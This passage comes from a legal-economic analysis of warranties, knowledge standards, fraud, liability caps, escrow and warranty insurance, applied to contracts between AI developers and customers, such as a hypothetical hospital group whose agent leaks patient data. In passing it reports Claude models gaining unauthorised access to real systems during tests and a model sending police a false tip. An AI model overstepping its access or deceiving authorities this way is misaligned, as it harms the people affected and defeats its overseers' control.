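Delaware's position was less certain for a time. In Eagle Force v. Campbell (2018), the state's Supreme Court noted the debate without resolving it, and the Chief Justice wrote separately that old Delaware law cast doubt on sandbagging. The Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, has since sided with buyers. In Arwood v. AW Site Services (2022), the buyer of a waste business had wide access to its records but failed to notice that the business overcharged customers. The court rejected the buyer's fraud claim but allowed its warranty claim. The judge wrote that Delaware "is, or should be, a pro-sandbagging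 jurisdiction", as quoted by Morris James, a Delaware law firm. The judge also doubted that carelessness, or even recklessness, would count as the knowledge needed to defeat a claim.

In the Dura Medic ruling of February 2025, the judge went further, reasoning that a warranty allocates risk, so the seller bears that risk whatever either side knew beforehand. He also held that an ordinary entire-agreement clause stops the seller relying on what it told the buyer outside the contract. The Delaware Supreme Court has not yet ruled directly on sandbagging, in which a buyer claims for breach of a warranty it knew was false before the deal closed. Most American sale contracts do not mention the practice, and few prohibit it.

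Allowing these claims means that the buyer can spend less on checking and nobody has to work out afterwards who knew what. Sellers object that a buyer who spots a problem should say so before signing. That objection is more persuasive for AI than for company sales, because the loss has usually not happened yet. If the hospital group says nothing when it knows that the agent pastes patient details into shared calendars, patients suffer leaks that the developer could have prevented. A fair contract might let the group keep its claim but require it to report any fault it knows about.

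### What a customer who read the system card can claim

Suppose the developer describes a leak fault in its system card, gives a flat warranty that is inconsistent with it, and leaves the fault off the schedule. Whether the hospital group can claim depends on the governing law and on how it learned of the fault:

| Source of the group's knowledge | Claim for breach of the flat warranty |
|---|---|
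| Disclosure schedule | None |
| System card, under Delaware law | Probably valid, because the card is not part of the contract |
| System card, under New York law | Probably lost, unless the group reserved its rights |
| News report or outside tester, under New York law | Probably valid |
| Any source, in a state that requires reliance | Doubtful |

The last row matters because lawyers usually count California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, among the states that require a buyer to have relied on a warranty before it can claim for a breach. The group should ask for a clause stating that nothing it knew or could have known affects its claims. That clause would not solve the problem for claims on warranty insurance, since insurers exclude matters the buyer already knew about.

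The developer will probably ask for the opposite, a clause that treats everything in its published cards as disclosed. English sellers often ask for similar treatment of all the documents they showed the buyer. A card can run to hundreds of pages, many about tests unrelated to the customer's use, and such a clause would make every fault the card reports an exception to the warranty. The hospital group could agree to list particular passages instead.

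### Whose knowledge counts

Disclosure schedules deal with faults the developer has found. For faults it has not found, the developer will want to add "to the developer's knowledge" to its warranty. The effect of that phrase depends on how the contract defines knowledge.

Actual knowledge is what a person was aware of. Constructive knowledge also includes what that person would have discovered through a reasonable inquiry, and it is the more common standard in sales of private American companies. The contract usually names the people whose knowledge counts, typically a few senior managers. With an AI developer, the hospital group would want that list to include the people who run safety tests and review incidents, because a chief executive may never see the logs.

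The false police tip illustrates the difference. Between July 18 and September 28, Anthropic could truthfully have warranted that, to its actual knowledge, no Claude model had sent the police false information. A flat warranty that no model had done so would have been false throughout that period. Under a constructive-knowledge standard, the parties would have had to argue over whether a reasonable company would have read those logs sooner.

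The same question arises from four more serious incidents, covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic reported three of them on July 30, after an AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed.

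On July 30, Anthropic had actual knowledge of three incidents. A customer could argue that Anthropic also had constructive knowledge of the fourth, because it already held the transcripts. Anthropic could answer that it had made a reasonable search in order to report quickly. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no other incident of similar or greater severity, a result Anthropic published 19 days before it found the police tip. The tip doesn't contradict that result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe, but it does show that a developer's knowledge depends on what it has searched for.

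The parties can avoid some of this argument by defining the inquiry. For example, the developer could agree to search its logs for unauthorised disclosures every quarter and read every alert. The contract should also cover automated monitoring. A filter may flag an event months before any of the named people reads the alert, and if the contract defines knowledge only as those people's awareness, the developer wouldn't count as knowing about the event until then. The hospital group could ask for a clause that treats the developer as knowing whatever its monitoring systems have flagged.

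Some contracts combine flat and qualified promises. In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Paragon Metals Holdings LLC v. Smith* (2026), the founder of a car-parts maker had warranted that the company had received no notice that its main customers would buy less, and that neither he nor the company knew that they would. If the company had received a letter from a main customer saying it would buy less, the founder could have breached the flat promise about notices even if nobody had opened the letter.

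An AI developer could similarly promise that it has received no report of a fault, which is easy to check, and qualify only its statement about unreported faults. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that in April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that some contractors had gained improper access to its models. One model had been available to them for roughly two weeks without filters to block dangerous biology requests. An unqualified warranty that the filters covered all access would have been false before the tip arrived, while a promise that no fault had been reported would have become false only when it did.

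### Whether the developer should have to look

In the hospital example, a knowledge qualifier can reduce the hospital group's $4 million recovery to zero. Suppose the developer promises only that, to its actual knowledge, the agent leaks in at most 1 session in 10,000. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000 but none of the named people knew this, the developer has kept its promise. Under a constructive knowledge standard, the hospital group could argue that a trial of 30,000 sessions would have produced about 15 leaks, and that no reasonable developer would promise a rate without running such a trial.

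The qualifier protects the developer less once the developer learns the truth. Suppose it renews the warranty each quarter and discovers the real leak rate at the end of the first. If it renews the warranty unchanged, it owes $3 million for 600 excess leaks over the remaining three quarters. If it lists the fault on the disclosure schedule instead, it owes nothing, but the hospital group can renegotiate or leave.

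Developers have a good argument for the knowledge qualifier because nobody can foresee everything a language model will do. If no reasonable test would have found a fault, liability for it cannot make the developer test more carefully. A warranty without the qualifier then works only as insurance, and the developer will charge for it. Some statutes on AI safety statements similarly excuse errors made in good faith.

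The argument for a flat warranty, which comes from Gilson, is that the developer can investigate far more cheaply than its customers can. No customer could have searched Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, however much it spent. If a fault is impossible to find, someone still has to bear the loss, and the developer can spread it across many customers unless the fault affects all of them at once.

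An actual-knowledge qualifier also rewards developers for not looking. Take again the developer that sees a 20% chance of its agent leaking at 1 in 2,000 and can charge an extra $1.5 million for the promised rate. A trial costing $100,000 would settle the question, and the hospital group could prove any breach. If the trial goes badly, the developer will admit it and give up the extra payment. Ignoring small payments due to chance, the developer can expect to gain:

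| | Without the trial | With the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flat warranty | $700,000 | $1.1 million |
| Warranty limited to actual knowledge | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |

Under the flat warranty, the trial is worth $400,000 to the developer because it avoids an expected $800,000 in compensation. Under the qualified warranty, the trial costs the developer $400,000, since the developer pays for results that can only lower its price. The hospital group could offer less for a qualified promise, but the developer would still do better by not testing.

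Developers have reasons other than warranties to look for faults. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, though no customer warranty required it to. Reputation and engineering needs may matter more than the wording of a contract, at least for a large developer that outsiders watch more closely than a small company selling one hospital product.

A sensible contract would probably use both forms. The developer could give flat warranties about things someone can count or check, such as the leak rate. A constructive knowledge standard with a defined search is more realistic for an open-ended statement, such as that the agent has no other tendency likely to harm patients, because a flat warranty might be false on the day the developer signed it.

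### Fraud

A knowledge qualifier doesn't protect a developer that lies. In Delaware, a buyer who claims fraud must prove that the seller made a false statement, knew it was false and intended the buyer to act on it, and that the buyer justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in Paragon that the buyer need only show that each of these elements is more likely than not. The court also allows the buyer to show that the seller was reckless instead of proving that it knew the statement was false.

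The founder in that case, Michael Smith, sold his company for $100 million. Before signing, he received a letter showing that a major customer would cut its orders, which would cost the company more than $4 million in revenue in 2019 alone. When the buyers asked about a passing reference to the letter, he told them that other orders would make up the difference. He later removed the letter from an email's attachments and described it in a few bullet points, which the buyers did not read. They had to put another $37 million into the company after closing.

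The trial judge found that Smith had intended to defraud the buyers but ruled against them because they had missed so many warning signs. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in July 2026 and sent the case back for the trial court to assess damages. As Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms That Imperfect Due Diligence Does Not Bar Contractual* explains, buyers are wilfully blind only if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so naively trusting the seller does not count. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026), in *Are Hints Disclosures?*, read the case as a warning that hints and partial disclosures may not protect a seller who is actively hiding the truth.

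A hospital group that had only skimmed a system card could therefore still claim fraud if the developer had lied in its warranty. But a buyer that actually knows a statement is false cannot justifiably rely on it. If the group had read and understood a passage containing the real leak rate, it would lose its fraud claim, even in a state where it could still sue for breach of warranty.

Fraud claims are valuable because they can override limits in the contract. In ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition, a 2006 Delaware case, the buyer of a publishing company had agreed to a $20 million limit on its claims in a $500 million deal. The court held that the limit would not protect a seller that had deliberately lied in the contract or had known that the company's warranties were false. A California statute similarly prevents companies from contracting out of liability for their own fraud. At a leak rate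 of 1 in 1,000, proof that the developer knew the true rate could let the hospital group recover the $5 million of losses above the cap.

Parties have more freedom to exclude fraud claims based on statements outside the contract, provided the buyer agrees that it did not rely on them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms contain no such agreement, so a false statement in a system card or a sales email might support a fraud claim. Courts sometimes accept these claims. *Del. Chancery Says Fraud Plaintiff Reasonably Relied on Buyers' Non-Contractual Reps* (2026) reports an example from July 2026, in which the seller of a payments company was deceived.

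Recklessness is harder to police. A developer that promises a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 without testing the agent may not know that the promise is false, but it is arguably indifferent to whether the promise is true. Delaware fraud law ordinarily covers such indifference, but a contract can exclude it. In Express Scripts v. Bracket (2021), the contract let the buyer recover from the seller only for "deliberate" fraud and otherwise left it to claim on an insurance policy. The Delaware Supreme Court overturned the buyer's $82 million jury award because the trial judge had told the jury that recklessness was enough.

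If the hospital group accepted both that definition of fraud and a warranty limited to actual knowledge, it would recover nothing under either from a developer that had never run the test.

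## Liability caps, time limits and escrow

A buyer who proves that a warranty was false may still recover only part of the loss, or nothing. The contract may exclude small claims, leave the first part of the loss with the buyer, cap the total payout and set a deadline for claims. The seller may also be unable to pay when the money is due.

### From a proved claim to a payment

In the earlier hypothetical $100 million sale, a publisher complained about training data. The buyer might settle with the publisher for $2 million and claim that sum from the seller. The contract excludes any claim below $50,000, a minimum that lawyers call a de minimis, to avoid disputes over small amounts. The $2 million claim is well above that minimum.

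The contract also has a basket of $500,000, which the buyer's total claims must exceed before the seller pays anything. CMS (2026), a law firm that studies European deals each year, describes two versions. If the buyer's claims total $2 million, the seller pays the full amount under a first-dollar basket, but only the $1.5 million above the threshold under an "excess only" basket, which Americans call a deductible.

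The cap applies next. A $10 million cap doesn't affect this claim, but it would leave the buyer bearing $20 million of a $30 million loss. Buyers usually can't avoid a cap by suing on some other legal ground. In 92% of the 2024 deals that SRS Acquiom studied, the contract made the indemnity the buyer's only remedy, though most of those contracts made an exception for fraud.

If the buyer gives notice before the escrow ends, the escrow agent normally keeps the disputed amount and returns the rest to the seller. The agent usually holds the disputed amount until both sides give joint instructions or a court or arbitrator makes a final decision. This protects the buyer, but because the agent does not judge the claim, a buyer can also hold up the seller's money by making an inflated claim just before the release date. Sellers therefore ask for terms that require a notice to describe the breach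 and give a reasonable estimate of the loss.

A minimum claim size can prevent a buyer from recovering under an AI warranty when the harm consists of many small losses. Each leak costs the hospital group $5,000, so a minimum claim size of $10,000 would exclude every leak, even if there were 1,000 of them. The contract should treat all the excess leaks in a year as one claim.

The leak warranty also has a deductible, because the group bears the cost of the first 200 leaks. With a first-dollar basket instead, the 201st leak would cost the developer just over $1 million. A developer whose true leak rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 would then expect to pay about $510,000 a year through bad luck, compared with $28,000 under the deductible. First-dollar baskets make more sense for a single defect, such as a missing licence, than for a count that varies by chance.

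### Company sales in the United States

SRS Acquiom administers escrows and represents selling shareholders after a sale closes. *2026 M&A Deal Terms Study* (Wallen, 2026) describes the firm's latest sample as more than 2,300 acquisitions of private companies that closed between 2020 and 2025. The firm provided services on all of them, and because it runs escrows, it probably sees more of them than other firms do. In 2025, 88% of the deals had an escrow or a similar holdback (Jenkins, 2026, *Study*).

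Terms differ sharply depending on whether the buyer has warranty insurance:

| | No insurance identified | Insurance identified |
|---|---|---|
| Median escrow for indemnity claims, 2025 | 10% of deal value | 0.5% |
| Average escrow for indemnity claims, 2025 | 11.3% | 2.2% |
| Deals in which general warranties survive closing, 2025 | 89% | 43% |
| Median liability cap, 2024 | 10% | 0.35% |

The survival figures come from SRS Acquiom's *New Analysis From the 2026 M&A Deal Terms Study* (2026), and the escrow figures from Fasken's *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), which summarises the study. The caps come from the previous year's edition of the study but seem stable. Seyfarth's *2026 Middle Market M&A SurveyBook* (2026), which covers more than 160 agreements signed in 2025 and early 2026, found median caps of 10% without insurance and 0.3% with it.

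SRS Acquiom reports that among 2024 deals with an escrow or holdback, 55% of liability caps equalled the amount set aside. When the two are equal, the buyer can recover the full amount set aside but generally nothing more.

The buyer also has to bring any claim quickly. The median survival period in the 2024 deals was 12 months, and only 9% of deals allowed more than 18. Seyfarth found a median of 15 months in uninsured deals, down from 18 the year before.

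In 32% of SRS Acquiom's 2025 deals, the warranties expired at closing, so the buyer had no claim against the seller afterwards unless it could prove fraud. The share was 41% in the American Bar Association's latest study, according to Business Law Today's *Announcing the ABA's 2025 Private Target Mergers & Acquisitions Deal Points Study*. Insurance may explain the difference, since 63% of the Association's deals mentioned it, compared with about 46% of those in SRS Acquiom's sample.

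Sellers have also become less willing to give a cybersecurity warranty, the one closest to the hospital group's concern. Fasken reports that the share of deals without one rose from 5% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, and suggests that rapid advances in AI may have made sellers nervous. One year's change in one firm's sample is weak evidence, but if Fasken is right, AI developers may also be reluctant to promise that their agents are secure.

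### European practice

CMS analysed 601 deals from 2025, again all ones on which the firm had advised. European buyers usually get a higher cap and more time, but they less often have any money set aside:

| Share of deals | Europe, 2025 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum claim size | 73% | 28% |
| Basket | 66% | 78% |
| First-dollar recovery, if there is a basket | 87% | 50% |
| Cap of 25% of the price or less | 38% | 93% |
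| More than 24 months to claim | 32% | 1% |
| Security for warranty claims | 20% | 59% |

In 28% of the European deals, the cap was the whole purchase price. Among the European deals with security, 40% let the buyer retain part of the price, 29% used an escrow account and 11% used a bank guarantee. Over the previous decade, 51% of such deals had used escrow accounts. CMS thinks buyers and sellers have moved to retentions because escrows are a burden to administer and guarantees are expensive. It links the overall decline in security to insurance.

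The European combination of a high cap and no escrow would suit a hospital group that buys from a large, solvent developer. If the developer is a start-up that can't pay, a high cap might be worth nothing, and the group would do better to have some money in escrow.

### What escrow adds and what it costs

An escrow puts money beyond the developer's reach. Without one, a start-up might spend its fees on computing power and have nothing left when a hospital group proves its claim. If the parties set up the account properly, the start-up's other creditors generally can't take the money, although a bankruptcy may delay payment.

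Escrow can also make recovery faster. SRS Acquiom's *2024 M&A Claims Insights Report* (2024) examined more than 850 deals whose escrows were fully released between mid-2022 and mid-2024. Buyers made at least one claim in 28% of them, and the median warranty claim was for 5% of the escrow. The parties resolved half of all claims within 2.8 months, and half of the disputed ones within 5.6 months. Insurers appear to be slower. SRS Acquiom (2025) cites a 2023 survey by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler in which 51% of respondents said that insurers took one to three years to pay a warranty claim.

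That comparison probably makes escrow look better than it is. SRS Acquiom sells escrow services, its sample excludes unresolved disputes, and buyers' insurance claims may be larger and more complicated.

The seller also has a reason to settle, because it can't use the disputed money until the dispute ends. Only 3.7% of the deals with claims had a claim that reached a judgment or an arbitrator's decision, up from about 1% in the firm's report two years earlier.

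Disputes about hidden liabilities are harder to settle. SRS Acquiom's *M&A Undisclosed Liability Claims and Earnout Achievement* (2025) reports that the median claim took 14 months to resolve, and that 12% of deals with such claims had at least one that went to judgment. The firm blames the high prices of 2021, which left buyers dissatisfied and sellers confident enough to fight. Claims about an AI agent's faults could take as long if the parties have to reconstruct what the agent did. An independent auditor's count of the leaks would leave them much less to argue about.

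A developer can't use money held in escrow for anything else. Suppose a start-up could earn 15% a year by investing in its own business, while the escrow account pays 4%. Each dollar in escrow then costs it 11 cents a year. An escrow of $400,000 would cost $44,000 a year, and one of $4 million would cost $440,000, or 11% of the hospital group's annual fee. The start-up would probably try to recover this by charging more.

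### How large an escrow the hospital group needs

If the parties based the usual American escrow of 10% on the annual fee, it would hold $400,000. The developer owes $4 million if its agent leaks in 1 session in 2,000. If the developer has no other money, the group bears the remaining $3.6 million.

A 10% cap would be worse still for the group, because it would apply even to a developer that could pay in full. At a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, the group would bear $8.6 million of the $9 million excess loss, compared with $5 million under a cap of twelve months' fees.

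Liability caps in company sales are a poor guide to caps for AI safety warranties. The price is a natural reference point for the cap in a share sale, because the buyer generally can't lose much more than it paid. A hospital's losses from using an AI agent depend on how many sessions the agent handles and how sensitive the data is, and they can easily exceed the fee.

The escrow also has to be large enough to deter a false claim. In the earlier example, the developer gains $1.5 million by hiding its true leak rate, so it must expect to pay more than that. Let E be the escrow, L the $4 million it would owe, p the chance that the group proves a breach, and s the chance that the developer pays the rest of the claim from its other money. The developer then expects to pay:

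p × [E + s(L − E)]

For this to exceed the gain m of $1.5 million, the escrow must be larger than:

(m/p − sL) / (1 − s)

This gives the following minimum escrows:

| Chance that the group proves a breach | Escrow needed if the developer would pay nothing else | Escrow needed if there is an even chance that it would pay the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 million | None |
| 75% | $2 million | None |
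| 60% | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $2 million |
| 40% | $3.75 million | $3.5 million |

An escrow of $400,000 could never deter a developer that would pay nothing else. If there is a 50% chance that the developer would pay the rest of the $4 million, a $400,000 escrow is enough only when the group has more than about a 68% chance of proving a breach. If the chance of proving a breach is below 37.5%, even an escrow of the full $4 million would be too small. Better monitoring of leaks would help the group more than a bigger escrow.

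### Other ways to secure payment

**Holding back fees.** The hospital group pays for the agent over time, so it could keep part of each payment until the auditor has counted the leaks. This is simpler than an escrow and doesn't require the developer to put up cash in advance. But the fund starts empty and may grow more slowly than the developer's debt. Suppose the fees are $1 million a quarter and the group holds back 40%. At a leak rate of 1 in 2,000, the developer owes $250,000 after three months, and the $400,000 held back covers it. After six months, the developer owes $1.5 million and the group holds only $800,000.

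By the end of the year, the group holds $1.6 million. That is slightly more than the developer gained by lying, so it would deter the lie if proof were certain. The developer also takes a risk, since a hospital short of cash might invent a complaint to avoid paying, so an independent count protects both sides.

**Refunding fees.** A promise to refund the year's fee if the agent exceeds the promised rate would save the group from proving its losses. In the main example, a full refund happens to equal the $4 million that the developer would owe under the warranty. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would cover less than half of the excess loss. A full refund for the 201st leak would also punish bad luck even more harshly than a first-dollar basket, so the refund should increase with the number of leaks. The group should ask for cash, because a credit against future bills is useless to a customer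 that leaves.

Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the hospital group when it presents specified documents, such as the auditor's certificate that the agent leaked 1,000 times. The bank checks the documents but doesn't investigate the dispute. After paying, it recovers the money from the developer. If a bank charged 2% a year, a letter of credit for $2.5 million would cost $50,000, compared with $275,000 for an escrow of the same size at the start-up's cost of capital. That price is realistic only for a developer that the bank trusts. A bank would probably ask a start-up to deposit cash as collateral, which would bring back most of the cost of escrow.

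**Surety bonds.** A surety, often an insurance company, guarantees that the developer will meet its obligations. Bonds are common in construction, where they protect the client if a builder abandons the work. A surety usually investigates before it pays and can rely on the developer's defences, so a bond pays more slowly than a letter of credit. Like a bank, the surety can demand its money back from the developer, so a solvent developer still bears the cost of its false claim. But banks and sureties mainly assess whether a company can repay them, so the hospital group could infer little from a low fee about whether the agent leaks.

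**Releasing an escrow in stages.** The group runs 500,000 sessions a quarter, enough to give good evidence about the leak rate within one quarter. The parties could put $2.5 million in escrow and release half if the auditor counts no more than 75 leaks in the first quarter. A developer whose agent leaks in 1 in 10,000 sessions, as promised, would average 50 leaks a quarter and pass more than 99.9% of the time. If the agent leaked twice as often, the developer would pass less than 1% of the time, and at 1 in 2,000 it would have almost no chance of passing.

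Early release would cut the start-up's cost for the year from $275,000 to about $172,000, but it depends heavily on how many leaks the auditor detects. If the auditor found only 25% of them, it would count about 62 leaks in the quarter for the agent that leaks in 1 session in 2,000, and that agent would pass about 95% of the time.

Updates are a further problem because a good first quarter is weak evidence about a new version. A developer that changed its model every few weeks would never get its money back if it had to restore the full escrow after every update. The parties could instead require this only after a major update, or waive the requirement if the developer runs a new trial of 30,000 sessions without a leak.

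### Escrow of code and model weights

Buyers of business software sometimes ask for a different kind of escrow, in which the supplier deposits its source code with a third party. The buyer receives the code if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI developer could similarly deposit a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

Escrow helps the customer keep the service running, but it doesn't compensate anyone for a leaked record. Even continuity is doubtful for AI, because the hospital group would need specialised computers and staff to run a large model, along with the developer's filters and other software. A start-up that builds on another company's model has no weights to deposit. A leading developer would be reluctant to deposit its own, because every extra copy is another target for thieves.

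A preserved model may be more useful as evidence. The version that caused a leak may be out of service by the time an arbitrator hears the case. If someone has kept it, with its filters, settings and logs, an expert can test whether it leaks as the hospital group alleges.

The developer could keep the copy and deposit only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered it. The arbitrator could then check that the developer had produced the right model, and nobody else would need to hold the weights. Better evidence also reduces the amount needed in financial escrow. If it raised the group's chance of proving a breach from 50% to 75%, a developer with no other money would need an escrow of $2 million instead of $3 million.

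### Faults that come to light late

A warranty on an agent's leak rate covers events throughout the contract year, so a claims deadline of twelve months from signing would leave no time to report a leak that happened on the last day. Leaks can also take a long time to discover. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip in its own logs, and a hospital may not learn of a misdirected record until a patient complains.

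Suppose each of the 1,000 leaks is equally likely to come to light at any time in the two years after it happens. The deadline then has a large effect on what the developer owes:

| Deadline after the end of the contract year | Leaks found in time | Developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 250 | $250,000 |
| 6 months | 500 | $1.5 million |
| 12 months | 750 | $2.75 million |
| 24 months | 1,000 | $4 million |

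With a six-month deadline, the developer owes no more than it gained from the false claim, so the warranty no longer deters lying, even if the group can prove every leak it finds.

Developers reasonably want a deadline, because they can't close their accounts or release an escrow while old claims are still possible, and because evidence deteriorates. A deadline that ran from the discovery of each leak would protect the hospital group better, but the developer would need an outer limit of perhaps three years. The parties could release most of the escrow soon after the year ends and hold the rest until that limit.

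Some contracts for company sales already give buyers extra time to claim under important warranties. In SRS Acquiom's 2024 deals, 37% of contracts did this for intellectual-property warranties, most often adding one to two years. A similar share set a higher cap for these warranties, commonly either a quarter to half of the purchase price or the full price. The hospital group could ask for a later deadline and a higher cap for the leak warranty, and accept the ordinary terms for the developer's other promises.

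## Warranty insurance in company sales

Since about 2015, American buyers have increasingly insured themselves against false warranties instead of relying on the seller to pay. National Law Review's *Managing Representation & Warranty Insurance Claims* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of medium-sized private company sales have this insurance. The policy nearly always covers the buyer, though the two sides negotiate who pays for it. If a warranty proves false, the buyer claims from the insurer, and an honest seller keeps most or all of the price.

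The insurer takes on the risk that the seller's statements about the company are false. It did not make those statements and has never run the business, so most of the insurance is designed to keep it from being misled.

### From quotation to signature

Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from Griffith's *Deal Insurance* (2020), which combines a survey of 92 insurers, brokers, lawyers and investors with an analysis of 544 sale contracts. A broker collects quotes, and the buyer chooses an insurer. The insurer's underwriters then read the draft contract, the disclosure schedule, the seller's documents and the reports by the buyer's lawyers and accountants.

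Underwriters check the buyer's investigation instead of repeating it. The check takes about two weeks, and sometimes only a weekend. Early American insurers repeated the whole investigation, which took weeks or months, and few buyers wanted the insurance.

The underwriting call comes next and typically lasts two hours. The underwriters and their lawyers ask the buyer's team what it examined, what it found and what it skipped. They rarely speak to the seller.

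What insurers learn about a company affects the coverage much more than the premium. In Griffith's survey, 79% of those who answered said that a problem was much more likely to lead to an exclusion than to a different premium. If the buyer never checked whether the company paid overtime correctly, for example, the insurer may exclude claims about overtime. The insurer can also cover a narrower version of a warranty than the one in the contract, such as one with a knowledge qualifier added. So an outsider could learn little about a particular seller from the premium, but rather more from the exclusions.

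When the policy starts, the buyer signs a no-claims declaration, which states that nobody on its deal team knows of a breach. It usually signs another at closing. In one large insurer's form, which Griffith quotes, the team includes everyone who supervised or carried out the investigation or negotiated the contract. The insurer does not pay for a breach that any of them actually knew about, even if Delaware law would let the buyer recover from the seller for it.

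The National Law Review guide lists other common exclusions: matters on the disclosure schedule, adjustments to the purchase price, breaches of covenants and forward-looking statements. An insurer will cover a warranty that last year's accounts are accurate, but not a forecast of next year's sales.

### A $100 million sale at current rates

In the invented $100 million sale, the buyer would typically choose a limit of 10% of the price, or $10 million. *Market Update 2025* (2025), by Lockton, a broker that places these policies, reports that most insurers now offer a retention that starts at 0.45% to 0.60% of the company's value and later drops to between 0.30% and 0.40%. Suppose the retention is $500,000 in the first year and $350,000 after that.

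A premium of 3% of the limit is a reasonable assumption. That was the typical rate in Griffith's 2018 survey. Recamara reports in *W&I claims hit $650 million as financial statement breaches drive severity surge* that the broker Marsh saw average North American rates for the first layer of cover fall by 14% in 2024 and rise by 16% in 2025. At 3%, the policy costs $300,000 before taxes and fees. It covers general warranties for three years, and tax and fundamental warranties, such as the seller's ownership of the shares, for six.

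| Buyer's loss | Insurer pays if the claim comes in the first year | Insurer pays if it comes later |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | Nothing | $50,000 |
| $2 million | $1.5 million | $1.65 million |
| $5 million | $4.5 million | $4.65 million |
| $30 million | $10 million | $10 million |

How the parties measure the loss can matter more than the retention. Suppose the buyer paid ten times the company's reported annual earnings of $10 million, which were overstated by $500,000. If the loss is one year's missing earnings, it falls entirely within the first-year retention. If the insurer accepts that the loss is the $5 million the buyer overpaid, it pays $4.5 million after the retention.

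Insurers dislike promising in writing to pay losses calculated as a multiple of lost earnings, but Griffith found that they will consider such losses if the sale contract does not rule them out. The Delaware court's Dura Medic decision has since strengthened buyers' position by accepting a multiple when the loss of earnings recurs, even if it is not permanent.

Griffith considers the insurance expensive, but he compares it unfairly with a loan. Using the 1% retention that was usual in 2018, he puts the cost of $10 million of cover at $1.35 million, or 13.5% of the limit, and says a company could have borrowed the money for less. His figure includes the whole $1 million retention, which the buyer pays only if it suffers a loss, and would have paid without a policy too. A loan also has to be repaid, unlike an insurance payout.

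### Making a claim

If the buyer discovers the overstated earnings in its first audit, it has to notify the insurer promptly. It must then prove that the warranty was false when the seller gave it and that this caused a loss, so disappointing sales after closing are not enough to support a claim.

The National Law Review guide warns that the insurer will first search the investigation reports, board papers and presentations to the buyer's investment committee for signs that the buyer already knew of the problem. A single sentence about weak accounting in these documents could hurt the buyer's claim.

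The amount of the loss is often the most contested part of a claim. Griffith's respondents estimated that insurers pay 62% of the losses buyers claim. One insurer complained of buyers who assume that a lost customer would have stayed forever, apply an unsupportable multiple and demand the whole sum immediately.

After paying a claim, the insurer may take over the buyer's right to sue the seller (subrogation). American policies generally allow this only for fraud, meaning a knowing misrepresentation intended to deceive. In one of Lockton's cases, a company's senior managers had manually inflated its reported revenue before the sale. The corrected accounts showed that the company had defaulted on its loans, and the restructuring that followed wiped out the buyer's investment. The insurers paid their full limits, a total of more than $60 million, and agreed to pursue the seller jointly with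 the buyer.

Insurers rarely assert this right. In Griffith's survey, 83% of respondents had never been involved in a case where an insurer did so. That may change. *2026 RWI Claims Report* (Spinelli, 2026) says that insurers are reconsidering how they pursue sellers as losses grow.

### How insurance changes the contract

To see what insurance does to a deal, Griffith compared 270 contracts that mentioned it with 274 that didn't, most of them from 2015 to 2018:

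| | Insured deals | Uninsured deals |
|---|---|---|
| Median limit on the seller's indemnity, as a share of the price | 1% | 10% |
| Contracts with a materiality scrape | 78% | 63% |
| Contracts that neither include nor exclude losses in the company's value | 86% | 71% |
| Warranties' share of the contract's words | 24% | 22% |
| Contracts that use constructive knowledge | 77% | 79% |

Sellers in insured deals risk much less of their own money. Their warranties are also slightly broader, since a seller has less reason to resist a materiality scrape when an insurer will pay. Griffith found no sign that the parties wrote shorter warranties or relied more on actual knowledge. But a contract doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the facts, and some of his respondents described quicker investigations and less careful disclosure schedules.

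Griffith acknowledges that the study has limits. He found respondents through his contacts and a conference mailing list, and about two-thirds were insurers or brokers. The contracts came from public filings, so most of the buyers were listed companies, even though he thinks private equity funds drive the market.

### Why buyers and sellers pay for it

Griffith finds the demand for this insurance puzzling. An insurer has to charge more than it expects to pay out, and large companies and investment funds can spread their own risks. If the seller refuses to give an indemnity, the buyer could accept the risk and offer a lower price. His respondents did not think insurers helped prevent losses or handled claims more efficiently, and lenders rarely insisted on a policy.

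He concludes that the explanation is how private equity funds pay their managers. A fund buys companies, sells them within several years and returns the money to its investors. Its managers earn a share of the profits only if returns are high enough, and money held in escrow lowers the measured return. Investors can spread their money over many funds, but managers can't diversify their careers in the same way. The insurance might therefore be a cost that managers impose on investors, or a sensible way for investors to keep managers from becoming too cautious.

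The market has since broadened. Marsh arranged 53% of its 2025 warranty insurance programmes for corporate buyers and 47% for private equity firms, the third year in a row that corporate buyers were ahead (Marsh, 2026). Griffith's explanation may still apply to sellers who want a clean exit, but it is harder to apply to a manufacturer that buys a competitor and intends to keep it.

A simpler motive may be that insurance can cost less than escrow. If money in escrow earns four percentage points less than the seller's other investments, locking up $10 million for a year costs the seller $400,000. The policy costs $300,000 and covers the buyer for longer.

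### Whether the seller still has a reason to be truthful

Griffith worries that insurance removes the threat of loss that makes a seller's warranty believable. In a $100 million sale, a 10% indemnity puts $10 million of the seller's money at risk. With insurance, a seller that bears only half of a $500,000 retention risks $250,000. The seller gave no indemnity in 65% of the policies Lockton placed in 2024 and 2025.

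Insurers reply that they check the buyer's investigation. Buyers also have their own reason to investigate, because they are about to pay $100 million. But Griffith points out that a buyer can lose cover either by finding a problem, since it then counts as known, or by failing to look, since the insurer then adds an exclusion. A buyer is therefore most likely to keep its cover if its investigation satisfies the insurer but finds nothing. Cable's *Comment on Griffith's Deal Insurance*, which draws on 18 interviews, found that insurers rely mainly on the parties and their lawyers to negotiate suitable warranties and investigate the company.

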